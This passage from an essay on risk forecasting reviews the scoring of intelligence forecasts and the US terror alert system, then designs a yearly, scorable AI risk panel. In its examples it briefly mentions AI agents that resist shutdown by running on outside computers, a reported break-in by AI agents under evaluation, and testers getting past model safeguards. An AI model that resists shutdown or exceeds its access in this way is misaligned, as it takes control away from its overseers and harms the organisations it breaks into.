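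Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, used the internal versions to score the division's forecasts. The reports contained 3,881 judgements, of which 2,315 were unconditional forecasts. The rest explained events or took the form "if X happens, then Y is likely". About 16% of the forecasts had no number because the analysts had used words like "could" or "might", which were too vague to translate into one. Two outside experts judged what had happened, but couldn't give a clear answer for about a fifth of the numbered forecasts, usually because the wording was too imprecise. A few smaller exclusions left 1,514 forecasts.

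The Brier score splits into the same three parts as Ana's and Ben's scores did. The table compares the analysts with someone who always gave the base rate.

| Part of the score | Analysts | Base rate every time |
|---|---|---|
| Miscalibration | 0.016 | 0 |
| Discrimination | 0.182 | 0 |
| Difficulty of the questions | 0.240 | 0.240 |
| Brier score | 0.074 | 0.240 |

The analysts scored 0.074 (0.016 − 0.182 + 0.240), which is very good. They put 94% of the forecasts on the correct side of 50%. Their discrimination (0.182) accounted for 76% of the difficulty term (0.240), compared with about 20% for the best political experts in an earlier study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. Senior analysts discriminated better than junior ones.

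The analysts' main fault was underconfidence. Events they called likely happened more often than they forecast, and events they called unlikely happened less often. The researchers observed in Policy Options that it is hard to be overconfident when you are right most of the time. But the analysts were most underconfident on difficult questions and on those that mattered most to policymakers. Mandel and Barnes suggest that people who have to defend a forecast to managers and sceptical officials learn to be cautious.

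A simple correction removes most of the fault. It converts each probability to odds and raises the odds to the power of 2.2:

corrected odds = (original odds)^2.2

A forecast of 75% has odds of 3 to 1. The correction raises these odds to the power of 2.2, which gives about 11.2 to 1, or 92%. It reduced the typical gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies from 12.7 percentage points to 4.2. But Mandel and Barnes chose the power that worked best on these same forecasts, so it would probably do somewhat worse on new ones.

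The exclusions don't explain the good result. When the researchers included the forecasts with unclear outcomes and gave them partial scores, the Brier score rose only to 0.090. When they counted every "could" and "might" as a 50% probability, it was 0.097.

A more serious worry is that the analysts chose what to forecast and may have favoured easy questions. Mandel and Barnes didn't compare the analysts' forecasts with simply predicting no change, a rule that individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament failed to beat. The follow-up study, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, examined 3,622 forecasts and translated the verbal probabilities in 2,013 of them into numbers. It again found very good calibration and discrimination, along with underconfidence. It found no support for the idea that easy topics were the main reason for the good results.

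This arrangement is attractive for a body like the Bulletin because it kept the numbers separate from the message. The board could keep its written statement and the Clock's seconds to midnight, and also record a probability for each prediction that can be checked within a year or so. It would have to publish those probabilities eventually, since an internal score doesn't help the public. It would also have to write more precisely, or it would be unable to score a fifth of its predictions because their outcomes were unclear, as happened to the Canadians.

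Feedback on the largest AI risks won't come as quickly. The Canadian forecasts covered periods of up to about a year, and the division produced more than 200 scorable ones annually. An AI panel that settled 20 questions a year would need about 75 years to match the full Canadian record. The events in that record also weren't rare. A difficulty of 0.240 means that either about 40% or about 60% of them happened, so the record doesn't show whether these analysts could tell a 1% risk from a 0.1% risk.

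The Canadian correction won't carry over to AI forecasts either. Mandel and Barnes warn other organisations not to make their forecasts more extreme without first studying their own records. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching the gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI reached it, so the Canadian correction would have made the forecast less accurate by lowering it to about 0.03%.

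### The American terror alert

The American government introduced the Homeland Security Advisory System in March 2002, six months after the attacks of 11 September. It rated the risk of terrorism as low (green), general (blue), significant (yellow), high (orange) or severe (red). The rating was meant to reflect both how likely an attack was and how bad it would be, but the government attached no number to any colour.

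Congress's auditors reported in GAO's *Homeland Security* (2004) that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which set the threat level, had not documented how it assessed intelligence or decided to change the colour. DHS did have four criteria: whether the information was credible, whether other sources confirmed it, how specific or imminent the threat was, and how serious the consequences could be. But officials said applying them was "inherently judgmental and subjective".

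Federal agencies and states that had to respond to the alerts told GAO that they generally didn't learn what the threat was or what to do about it, and many heard about colour changes from the news. Most of the agencies already worked at a high level of security, so an orange alert added little. At a U.S. House hearing about two years after the launch, one speaker warned that Americans might become "color blind" to the signals.

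The US terrorism threat level changed 17 times, reached red once and never fell to blue or green (Zuckerman 2012, *National Terrorism Threat Level*). By April 2011, it had stayed the same for nearly five years, at orange for aviation and yellow for everything else (The Washington Times 2011).

In 2009 Janet Napolitano, the secretary of homeland security, gave a task force 60 days to review the system. It found indifference at best and "a disturbing lack of public confidence" at worst, as quoted in Government Executive's *Task force proposes new three-level alert system* (2009). Even the government's own advisers weren't sure of the current colour, so the public probably wasn't either. In the minutes of the meeting that approved the findings, the Homeland Security Advisory Council's *Summary of Teleconference Held on September 15, 2009* (2009), one council member believed that New York, Washington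 and probably most big cities had been on permanent orange since 2001. The chairman replied that he thought most of the country was still on yellow.

The task force split evenly on whether to keep the colours but agreed on several faults. In its summary, reprinted by Security Debrief, it complained that the level went up more easily than it came down, and wrote that "the escalators need to run both ways." Presumably officials feared lowering the level shortly before an attack. The task force proposed that any raised alert should return to a baseline within 15 days unless credible intelligence justified keeping it. It also asked for written criteria, a protocol for applying them, and a public explanation afterwards of what had become of each threat.

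It also found that the system had worked reasonably well for police forces, fire departments and companies, which had made detailed plans for each level.

Napolitano abolished the colours in April 2011. In the White House's *The New National Terrorism Advisory System* (2011), she promised alerts only for a specific or credible threat. Each would describe the threat as elevated or imminent, summarise what the government knew, advise people what to do, and include an end date.

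The new system's standard for alerts was so high that for years DHS issued none. In a Stanford thesis, Grossman (2015) described the system as silent since its inception and judged both it and its predecessor ineffective. DHS's *Update to the National Terrorism Advisory System* acknowledges that the department had never issued an alert, because no threat had met the standard, and adds "bulletins" for more general dangers.

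DHS's *National Terrorism Advisory System Bulletin* (2025), published in June 2025 during a conflict with Iran, was set to expire on 22 September. When the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026, HSToday's *Iran Strike Operation Epic Fury Underway* (2026) criticised the department for having issued no alert by the second day. Salon (2026) reported that there was still no advisory in force in mid-March. Americans couldn't tell whether the department thought the danger was low or had nothing specific to report. A yearly assessment avoids that ambiguity because it comes out whether or not there is news.

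The terror alert is weak evidence that a rating without a method loses its audience. Its critics complained at least as much about vague threats and missing advice as about unwritten procedures, and the Doomsday Clock still makes headlines with no published procedure. The alert also required people to stay vigilant every day for years, which is much more demanding than paying attention to the Clock each January.

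An AI panel could still borrow the end date by applying it to individual reasons rather than to the whole rating. A terrorist plot may pass in two weeks, but the danger from AI could build up over decades, so a rating that returned to normal by default would be misleading. If American deregulation had expired as a reason after each of IMD's announcements, the team would have had to explain what was new about it before using it to move the hands again.

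## What a checkable yearly AI risk panel would have to do

An AI panel could keep much of what the Bulletin's board does now. Its members would still read the evidence, argue about it and publish a statement every January. But they would also write down their questions and their own answers before the argument, and let somebody else score those answers a year later. For a panel of 30 people that first reports in January 2028, the cycle could run like this:

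1. March 2027: the organisers define the harms, write the questions and choose a rule for combining answers. An independent archive records all of this with a date.
2. June: they publish the members' names, their interests and how they were selected.
3. September: each member answers alone, with reasons.
4. October: the members discuss the questions on which they disagree most.
5. November: each member answers again, alone.
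6. January 2028: the panel publishes its estimates, including forecasts for the coming year.
7. January 2029: the archive scores those forecasts, and the panel publishes the scores beside its new estimates.

The Bulletin's board already meets in June and November, so it could fit most of this into its present calendar.

### Harms, thresholds and dates

The organisers have to describe each harm so that people would recognise it if it happened. In September 2026, the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI wrote in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* that people have lost control when they "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an AI system that acts by itself. This describes the worry, but two people could watch the same incident and disagree about "reliably". The organisers could instead ask whether an AI agent will keep running on outside computers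 for at least a week after its developer tries to stop it, as confirmed by the developer or a national cybersecurity agency.

Several thresholds for deaths work better than one. The panel could ask about AI-caused disasters that kill at least 100 people, at least 10,000 and at least a million. The smaller disasters will probably come first, if any come, so people using the archive can score those forecasts sooner. Financial losses need their own thresholds. Saeri and colleagues put deaths, financial losses and damage to democracy into a single "catastrophic" level, and acknowledge that small changes in its wording could have moved some risks across their 10% line.

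The panel also needs a rule for what counts as "AI-caused". In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which reports on a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out that public databases of software flaws typically don't record whether AI played a part in an attack. Three judges, named beforehand, could decide by majority whether a disaster would probably have happened without AI.

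The panel also needs to estimate the chance of each harm over two periods, the next five years and the time left before a fixed date. Suppose the risk of a disaster is a constant 1% a year. In January 2028, the chance of one within five years is 4.9%, and so is the chance of one before 2033. If no disaster happens that year, the five-year chance is still 4.9% in January 2029, but the chance before 2033 has fallen to 3.9% because only four years remain. Outsiders can use the five-year estimates to see whether the present danger has changed, and the fixed-date estimates to test whether the panel changes its forecasts too much.

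### Who sits on the panel

Readers need to know who answered, who declined and who paid. Saeri and colleagues published the entry rule for their Delphi study, which required at least two years in a relevant job or at least three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. They also disclosed that the Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the work and reviewed its design. NORC's *12 Pillars of Panel Transparency*, a checklist from an American survey organisation, also covers response rates and the share of members who drop out. EQUATOR Network's *The LEADING guideline*, a medical standard available since 2025, covers how to report the work of expert panels that make diagnoses. Kennette Benedict said the Bulletin's board also makes diagnoses.

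Even with an entry rule, the organisers could choose anyone who qualified, and Field's survey suggested how much the mix of people can shift an average. The organisers could reserve ten seats each for people who build AI, people who study its harms and forecasters with good records, then fill each group by lottery. If the panel published each group's average answer, outsiders could see whether company employees gave lower estimates, and no individual would have to defend a figure to an employer.

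### What would change the panel's mind

A panel that waits until events have happened to decide which ones count as bad news can justify almost any change to its estimate. Experts may also give too much weight to a recent, high-profile failure, as *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) warns. So each November the members should list events that could happen in the coming year and state what their estimate would be if each one did or didn't happen.

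*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* suggests two such triggers for reassessing how soon AGI might arrive: AI completing several-week software projects on its own, and AI automating more than half of AI research. The first is nearly ready to use, but the second needs a definition because two companies could measure the automated share of their research quite differently.

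People who disagree about the danger should choose the events together. In an earlier Forecasting Research Institute project, 22 experts and forecasters tried this. One side put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and the other at 0.12%. Together they looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates most. The list must include events that would lower the panel's estimate as well as events that would raise it. For example, the estimate might fall if testers failed for a whole year to get round any leading model's safeguards.

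Some of these events will happen between January updates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* argues that yearly assessments will be too slow if transformative AI arrives in the late 2020s. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe generally agreed that new evidence, not just the calendar, should prompt an update.

The UN's panel has already worked this way. It released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, as Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) reported. On 21 September it published a brief on that summer's break-in at Hugging Face by AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating. In the brief, the panel doesn't predict a severe loss of control or treat the uncertainty as reassuring. That position is careful, but the panel doesn't say how far the break-in changed its view of the danger.

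An AI panel could reopen only the questions that a listed event affects, answer them within 30 days and label the result an interim estimate. Readers would still use the January figures to compare years.

### Collecting the estimates

According to *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), SaferAI asked its experts to give a written reason for every estimate, then focused discussion on the points where they disagreed most. An AI panel could do the same. Saeri and colleagues saved their participants time by pre-filling each round with their earlier answers. That is sensible within a single year, but members who see last January's figure before they start will probably stay close to it. The organisers could instead show members that figure between the two rounds, so that anyone who has changed their mind notices and can explain why.

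All this takes time. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* reports that one of SaferAI's cyberattack models called for 50 estimates from each expert, although the team reduced the load by leaving out steps that already had at least an 85% chance of success. An AI panel could reduce it by giving each member a random half of the short-term questions. Paying 30 members for 20 hours a year at $200 an hour would cost $120,000, not counting staff; the hours and hourly rate are invented for illustration. Some forecasters work for much less. The Social Science Prediction Platform offers a $300 bonus to those who complete 12 months and finish in the top half for accuracy, according to its page *About the Forecasting Panel*.

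The way members are paid can distort their answers. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski et al., 2021) explains that forecasters paid according to a scoring rule like Brier's earn most, on average, by reporting what they believe. A prize for the single best forecaster undermines this incentive, because someone who has to beat 29 others may do better by exaggerating and hoping to get lucky.

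A panel may find it harder to recruit suitable experts than to raise money. Workshop participants said that few experts know both AI and a field such as biology well enough. Some wanted to find out whether language models could stand in for such experts, but Jackson and colleagues point out that the estimates would then come from the same kind of system the panel is judging. A panel could publish a language model's answers for comparison but leave them out of the average.

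Some experts will refuse to put a number on something that has never happened. The philosopher Price (2023) argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that people who manage risks often have only rough, disputed probabilities from expert judgement, and must work with them whenever doing nothing is also a choice. He recalls that NASA's managers aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of a catastrophic space shuttle failure, while the engineers surveyed by the physicist Richard Feynman put the risk at about 1 in 100. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights. The engineers didn't have a long record to count from either, but anyone who had compared the two figures before the Challenger disaster of 1986 would have known something was wrong. Members of an AI panel could give a range or skip a question, provided the panel reported how many did so.

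Companies hold some of the best evidence and keep it secret. The workshop's participants favoured disclosure in tiers, with general findings for everyone and details only for trusted technical bodies. They also wanted legal protection (safe harbour) for anyone who reports a risk in good faith before a fix exists. They cited NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which has collected confidential reports from people in aviation since 1976.

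An AI panel could let five members read confidential test results, then publish the average of their estimates from before and after reading them. If the average rose from 5% to 9%, the public would learn that the hidden evidence was worrying without seeing it. A company might respond by sharing nothing the next year, so the panel should also list the companies that shared their results.

### Splitting a revision into its causes

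In an invented example, the panel's headline figure is its members' average probability that an AI-caused disaster will kill at least a million people before 2050. The figure rises from 4% in January 2028 to 6% in January 2029, and in that time ten of the 30 members are replaced. The average among the 20 who stay rises from 4% to 5%, and the ten new members average 8%, so the new figure is (20 × 5% + 10 × 8%) ÷ 30 = 6%.

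Half of the two-point rise therefore comes from the change in membership. The panel can break down the other half if it listed possible events in advance. Suppose the 20 returning members had given a 25% chance that an AI agent would keep running for a week after its developer tried to stop it. They had also said their risk estimate would be 5.5% if this happened and 3.5% if it didn't, which, weighted by those chances, averages to their original 4%. It happened, but they raised their estimate only to 5%, so they have to say what good news lowered it by half a point.

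| Cause | Effect on the headline |
|---|---|
| The listed event happened | +1.5 points |
| Other news, which the returning members must explain | −0.5 points |
| New members | +1.0 point |
| Total | +2.0 points |

The ten who left also averaged 4% in this example, so their departure changed nothing. In general:

change in headline = change among those who stayed + effect of arrivals + effect of departures

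The effect of arrivals is this year's headline figure minus this year's average among the members who stayed. The effect of departures is last year's average among the members who stayed minus last year's headline figure. If the ten who left had averaged 7%, last year's headline figure would have been 5%. In the rise to 6%, returning members would then have added one point, arrivals would have added one, and departures would have subtracted one.

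The new members' 8% may partly reflect new evidence. To find out, the organisers could appoint members a year early and record their answers without counting them. If the ten had already said 8% in January 2028, that would mean they see more danger than their colleagues do. If they had said 6%, that would mean they too have reacted to the year's events.

Changing membership is also a problem in surveys of economic forecasters. *The Wisdom of a Kalman Crowd* (2019) reports turnover of 15% to 23% for the Philadelphia Fed's panel. *On the Aggregation of Probability Assessments* (2020) reports that none of the 103 forecasters in the European Central Bank's survey between 1999 and 2019 took part continuously.

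*Predictive Synthesis under Sporadic Participation* (Johnson, Luciani and colleagues, 2026) shows that the bank's combined inflation forecast can jump because forecasters join or leave, even when nothing has changed in the economy. Membership is especially unstable in times of economic stress, when people most want to know whether the risk has risen. The paper's remedy is to estimate what each absent forecaster would have said from the answers of those who replied. That method drew on nearly 25 years of forecasts, which a new AI panel would not have. The panel would do better to publish how returning members' answers changed, as the Forecasting Research Institute did for the 264 people who rated AI's importance twice.

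### Asking the old and new wording side by side

Sooner or later the panel will want to improve a question. Suppose it decides that the disaster question should also count financial losses of more than $1 trillion. For one year it asks both versions, with these invented results:

| January | Old wording | New wording |
|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 6% | – |
| 2030 | 6.5% | 9% |
| 2031 | – | 10% |

If the panel had switched entirely to the new wording in 2030, readers would have seen a jump from 6% to 9%. Because the panel used both wordings that year, readers can see that only half a point of the rise reflects a change of mind about the danger, and the other 2.5 points come from the new wording. They can also roughly convert later figures to the old wording, so the 10% of 2031 becomes about 10% × 6.5 ÷ 9 = 7.2%.

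The conversion assumes that the ratio between the probabilities for the two versions stays the same, which will be false if the danger to the economy grows faster than the danger to life. After several changes to the question, a comparison with the first year would mean very little. Every member should answer both versions, and half should see the old one first. The new version includes everything the old one counts, so a member who gives the new one a lower probability has made a mistake, which the organisers can point out at once.

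### Questions that resolve within a year

The panel needs short-term questions of several kinds, because a single strong model could decide all the questions about test scores at once. These examples are for 2028:

| Kind | Question | How the answer could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Will METR report an 80% time horizon at least eight times the longest it had reported by the end of 2027? | Companies may train their models for such tasks |
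| Incidents | Will AI agents under test break into an outside organisation's computers, by the developer's or the victim's own account? | Companies may become more or less willing to report |
| Safeguards | Will ten named testers, given 40 hours, get a leading model to answer half of a secret list of forbidden requests? | The testers may have become more skilful |
| Policy | Will the European Commission fine a developer under the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models? | A fine may reflect stricter enforcement or worse conduct |

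Small details in a question's wording can decide the result. The official 2025 result on SWE-Bench Verified was 80.9%, but Epoch AI got 87% when it counted every problem solved at least once by any of the many models it had run. A panel asking about the best score has to specify whether it means one model in one attempt.

Companies can also optimize for whatever the panel measures. Models often reach near-maximum scores on leading tests within two years, and test questions leak into training data. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends some tests that add new questions every month and others with strict access controls. The panel could also keep a quarter of its own questions secret until the year ends. Until then, the archive would publish only a digital fingerprint of each one, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the text.

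The panel has its own reason to cheat, since easy questions produce good scores. It could let its critics write half of them.

### How many questions scoring needs

Suppose the panel gives a probability of about 10% to each of 100 events. If it is perfectly calibrated, about ten of them will happen, but chance alone will make the number vary. For n independent questions with probability p, the standard error, which is the typical size of that variation, is:

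standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n) = √(0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 100) = 0.03

That is three percentage points. Even if exactly ten events happen, the true frequency could easily be anywhere from about 4% to 16%.

| Stated probability | Independent questions | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 3 points |
| 10% | 900 | 1 point |
| 1% | 100 | 1 point |
| 1% | 10,000 | 0.1 points |

A panel that asks 40 questions a year, and gives ten of them a probability near 10%, will need ten years to collect 100 forecasts near 10%. Adding members doesn't shorten this, because a question answered by 300 people still has only one outcome. Related questions also provide less evidence than independent ones. If the outcomes of any two questions have a correlation of 0.05, then 100 questions are worth about 17 independent ones, and the standard error of the observed frequency is about seven percentage points.

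Large errors show up much sooner. Suppose the panel assigns a 10% chance to each of 20 unrelated events, and seven of them happen. If the panel were well calibrated, the chance of seven or more happening would be only about 1 in 400. In its first few years, the panel should therefore report only whether it has passed a crude test like this and whether it beat two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend, that individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament couldn't beat.

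### What the panel publishes and who keeps it

If 29 panel members say 1% and one says 60%, the average is 3% and the median is 1%, and readers who see only those figures won't know that one member is extremely worried. The panel should therefore publish all 30 answers under code names that stay the same from year to year, and let any member add a page of dissent. It can weight the answers equally at first, since nobody will have a long enough record to justify anything else.

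Most news reports will still carry one number, but the panel can choose which one. In the invented example, its press release could begin, "The same 20 experts who said 4% last year now say 5%." This is less dramatic than reporting a rise from 4% to 6%, and harder to misread.

An independent archive should hold the questions, the answers and the rule for combining them, and should decide how each question resolved. The workshop's participants insisted that nobody should both work for an AI developer and audit it, and the same reasoning applies to a panel that scores its own forecasts. They also worried that companies and governments would put pressure on a body modelled on the IPCC, because the IPCC works by consensus. Averaging private answers by rule leaves much less to negotiate, although anyone who wanted a lower figure could still try to influence who joins the panel.

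Regulators could use such an archive. The code of practice under the EU's AI Act asks developers of the most advanced models to estimate systemic risks with "state of the art" methods but doesn't specify them. California's SB 53 and the commitments companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit also leave the method largely open, according to Jackson and colleagues. These rules apply to developers and don't require an outside panel. But a developer that had to estimate the risk of losing control of a model could adopt the panel's definition, and a regulator could then compare the developer's figure with the panel's.

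### A smaller reform that keeps the clock

The Bulletin could do part of this without changing the Clock. The board would still set the hands by discussion and hold its press conference, but it would also publish an annex.

Before the November meeting, each board member would privately write down the setting they would choose, and the annex would show the spread. A four-second move would mean something quite different if 18 members had ranged from 60 to 95 seconds than if they had all said 85. The staff would then turn 10 or 20 concerns from the statement into questions about the coming year, such as whether the United States will carry out an explosive nuclear test. The members would give a probability for each, and the next annex would show how those forecasts scored.

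| What a reader could check | Clock now | Clock with annex | Full AI panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the experts' predictions came true | No | 10 to 20 a year | About 40 a year |
| How far the experts disagree | No | Yes | Yes, with reasons |
| Whether new members caused a change | No | Yes, if the annex separates them | Yes |
| How much of a change is due to AI | No | No | The panel covers only AI |
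| What level of risk the headline stands for | No | No | Yes |

The annex would probably take each member a few hours a year. It doesn't need to include a probability of global catastrophe, which journalists would surely report instead of the time on the Clock. The Clock's seconds still wouldn't measure a defined quantity, so the annex wouldn't show whether 85 seconds was the right setting. Over several years, though, it would show whether the members who chose the setting were good at predicting developments in the fields that worried them.

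To begin, IMD would only have to set a level for each signal it listed in March 2026, give the probability that the signal will reach that level before the next update, and say how many minutes the clock's hands would move if it did.
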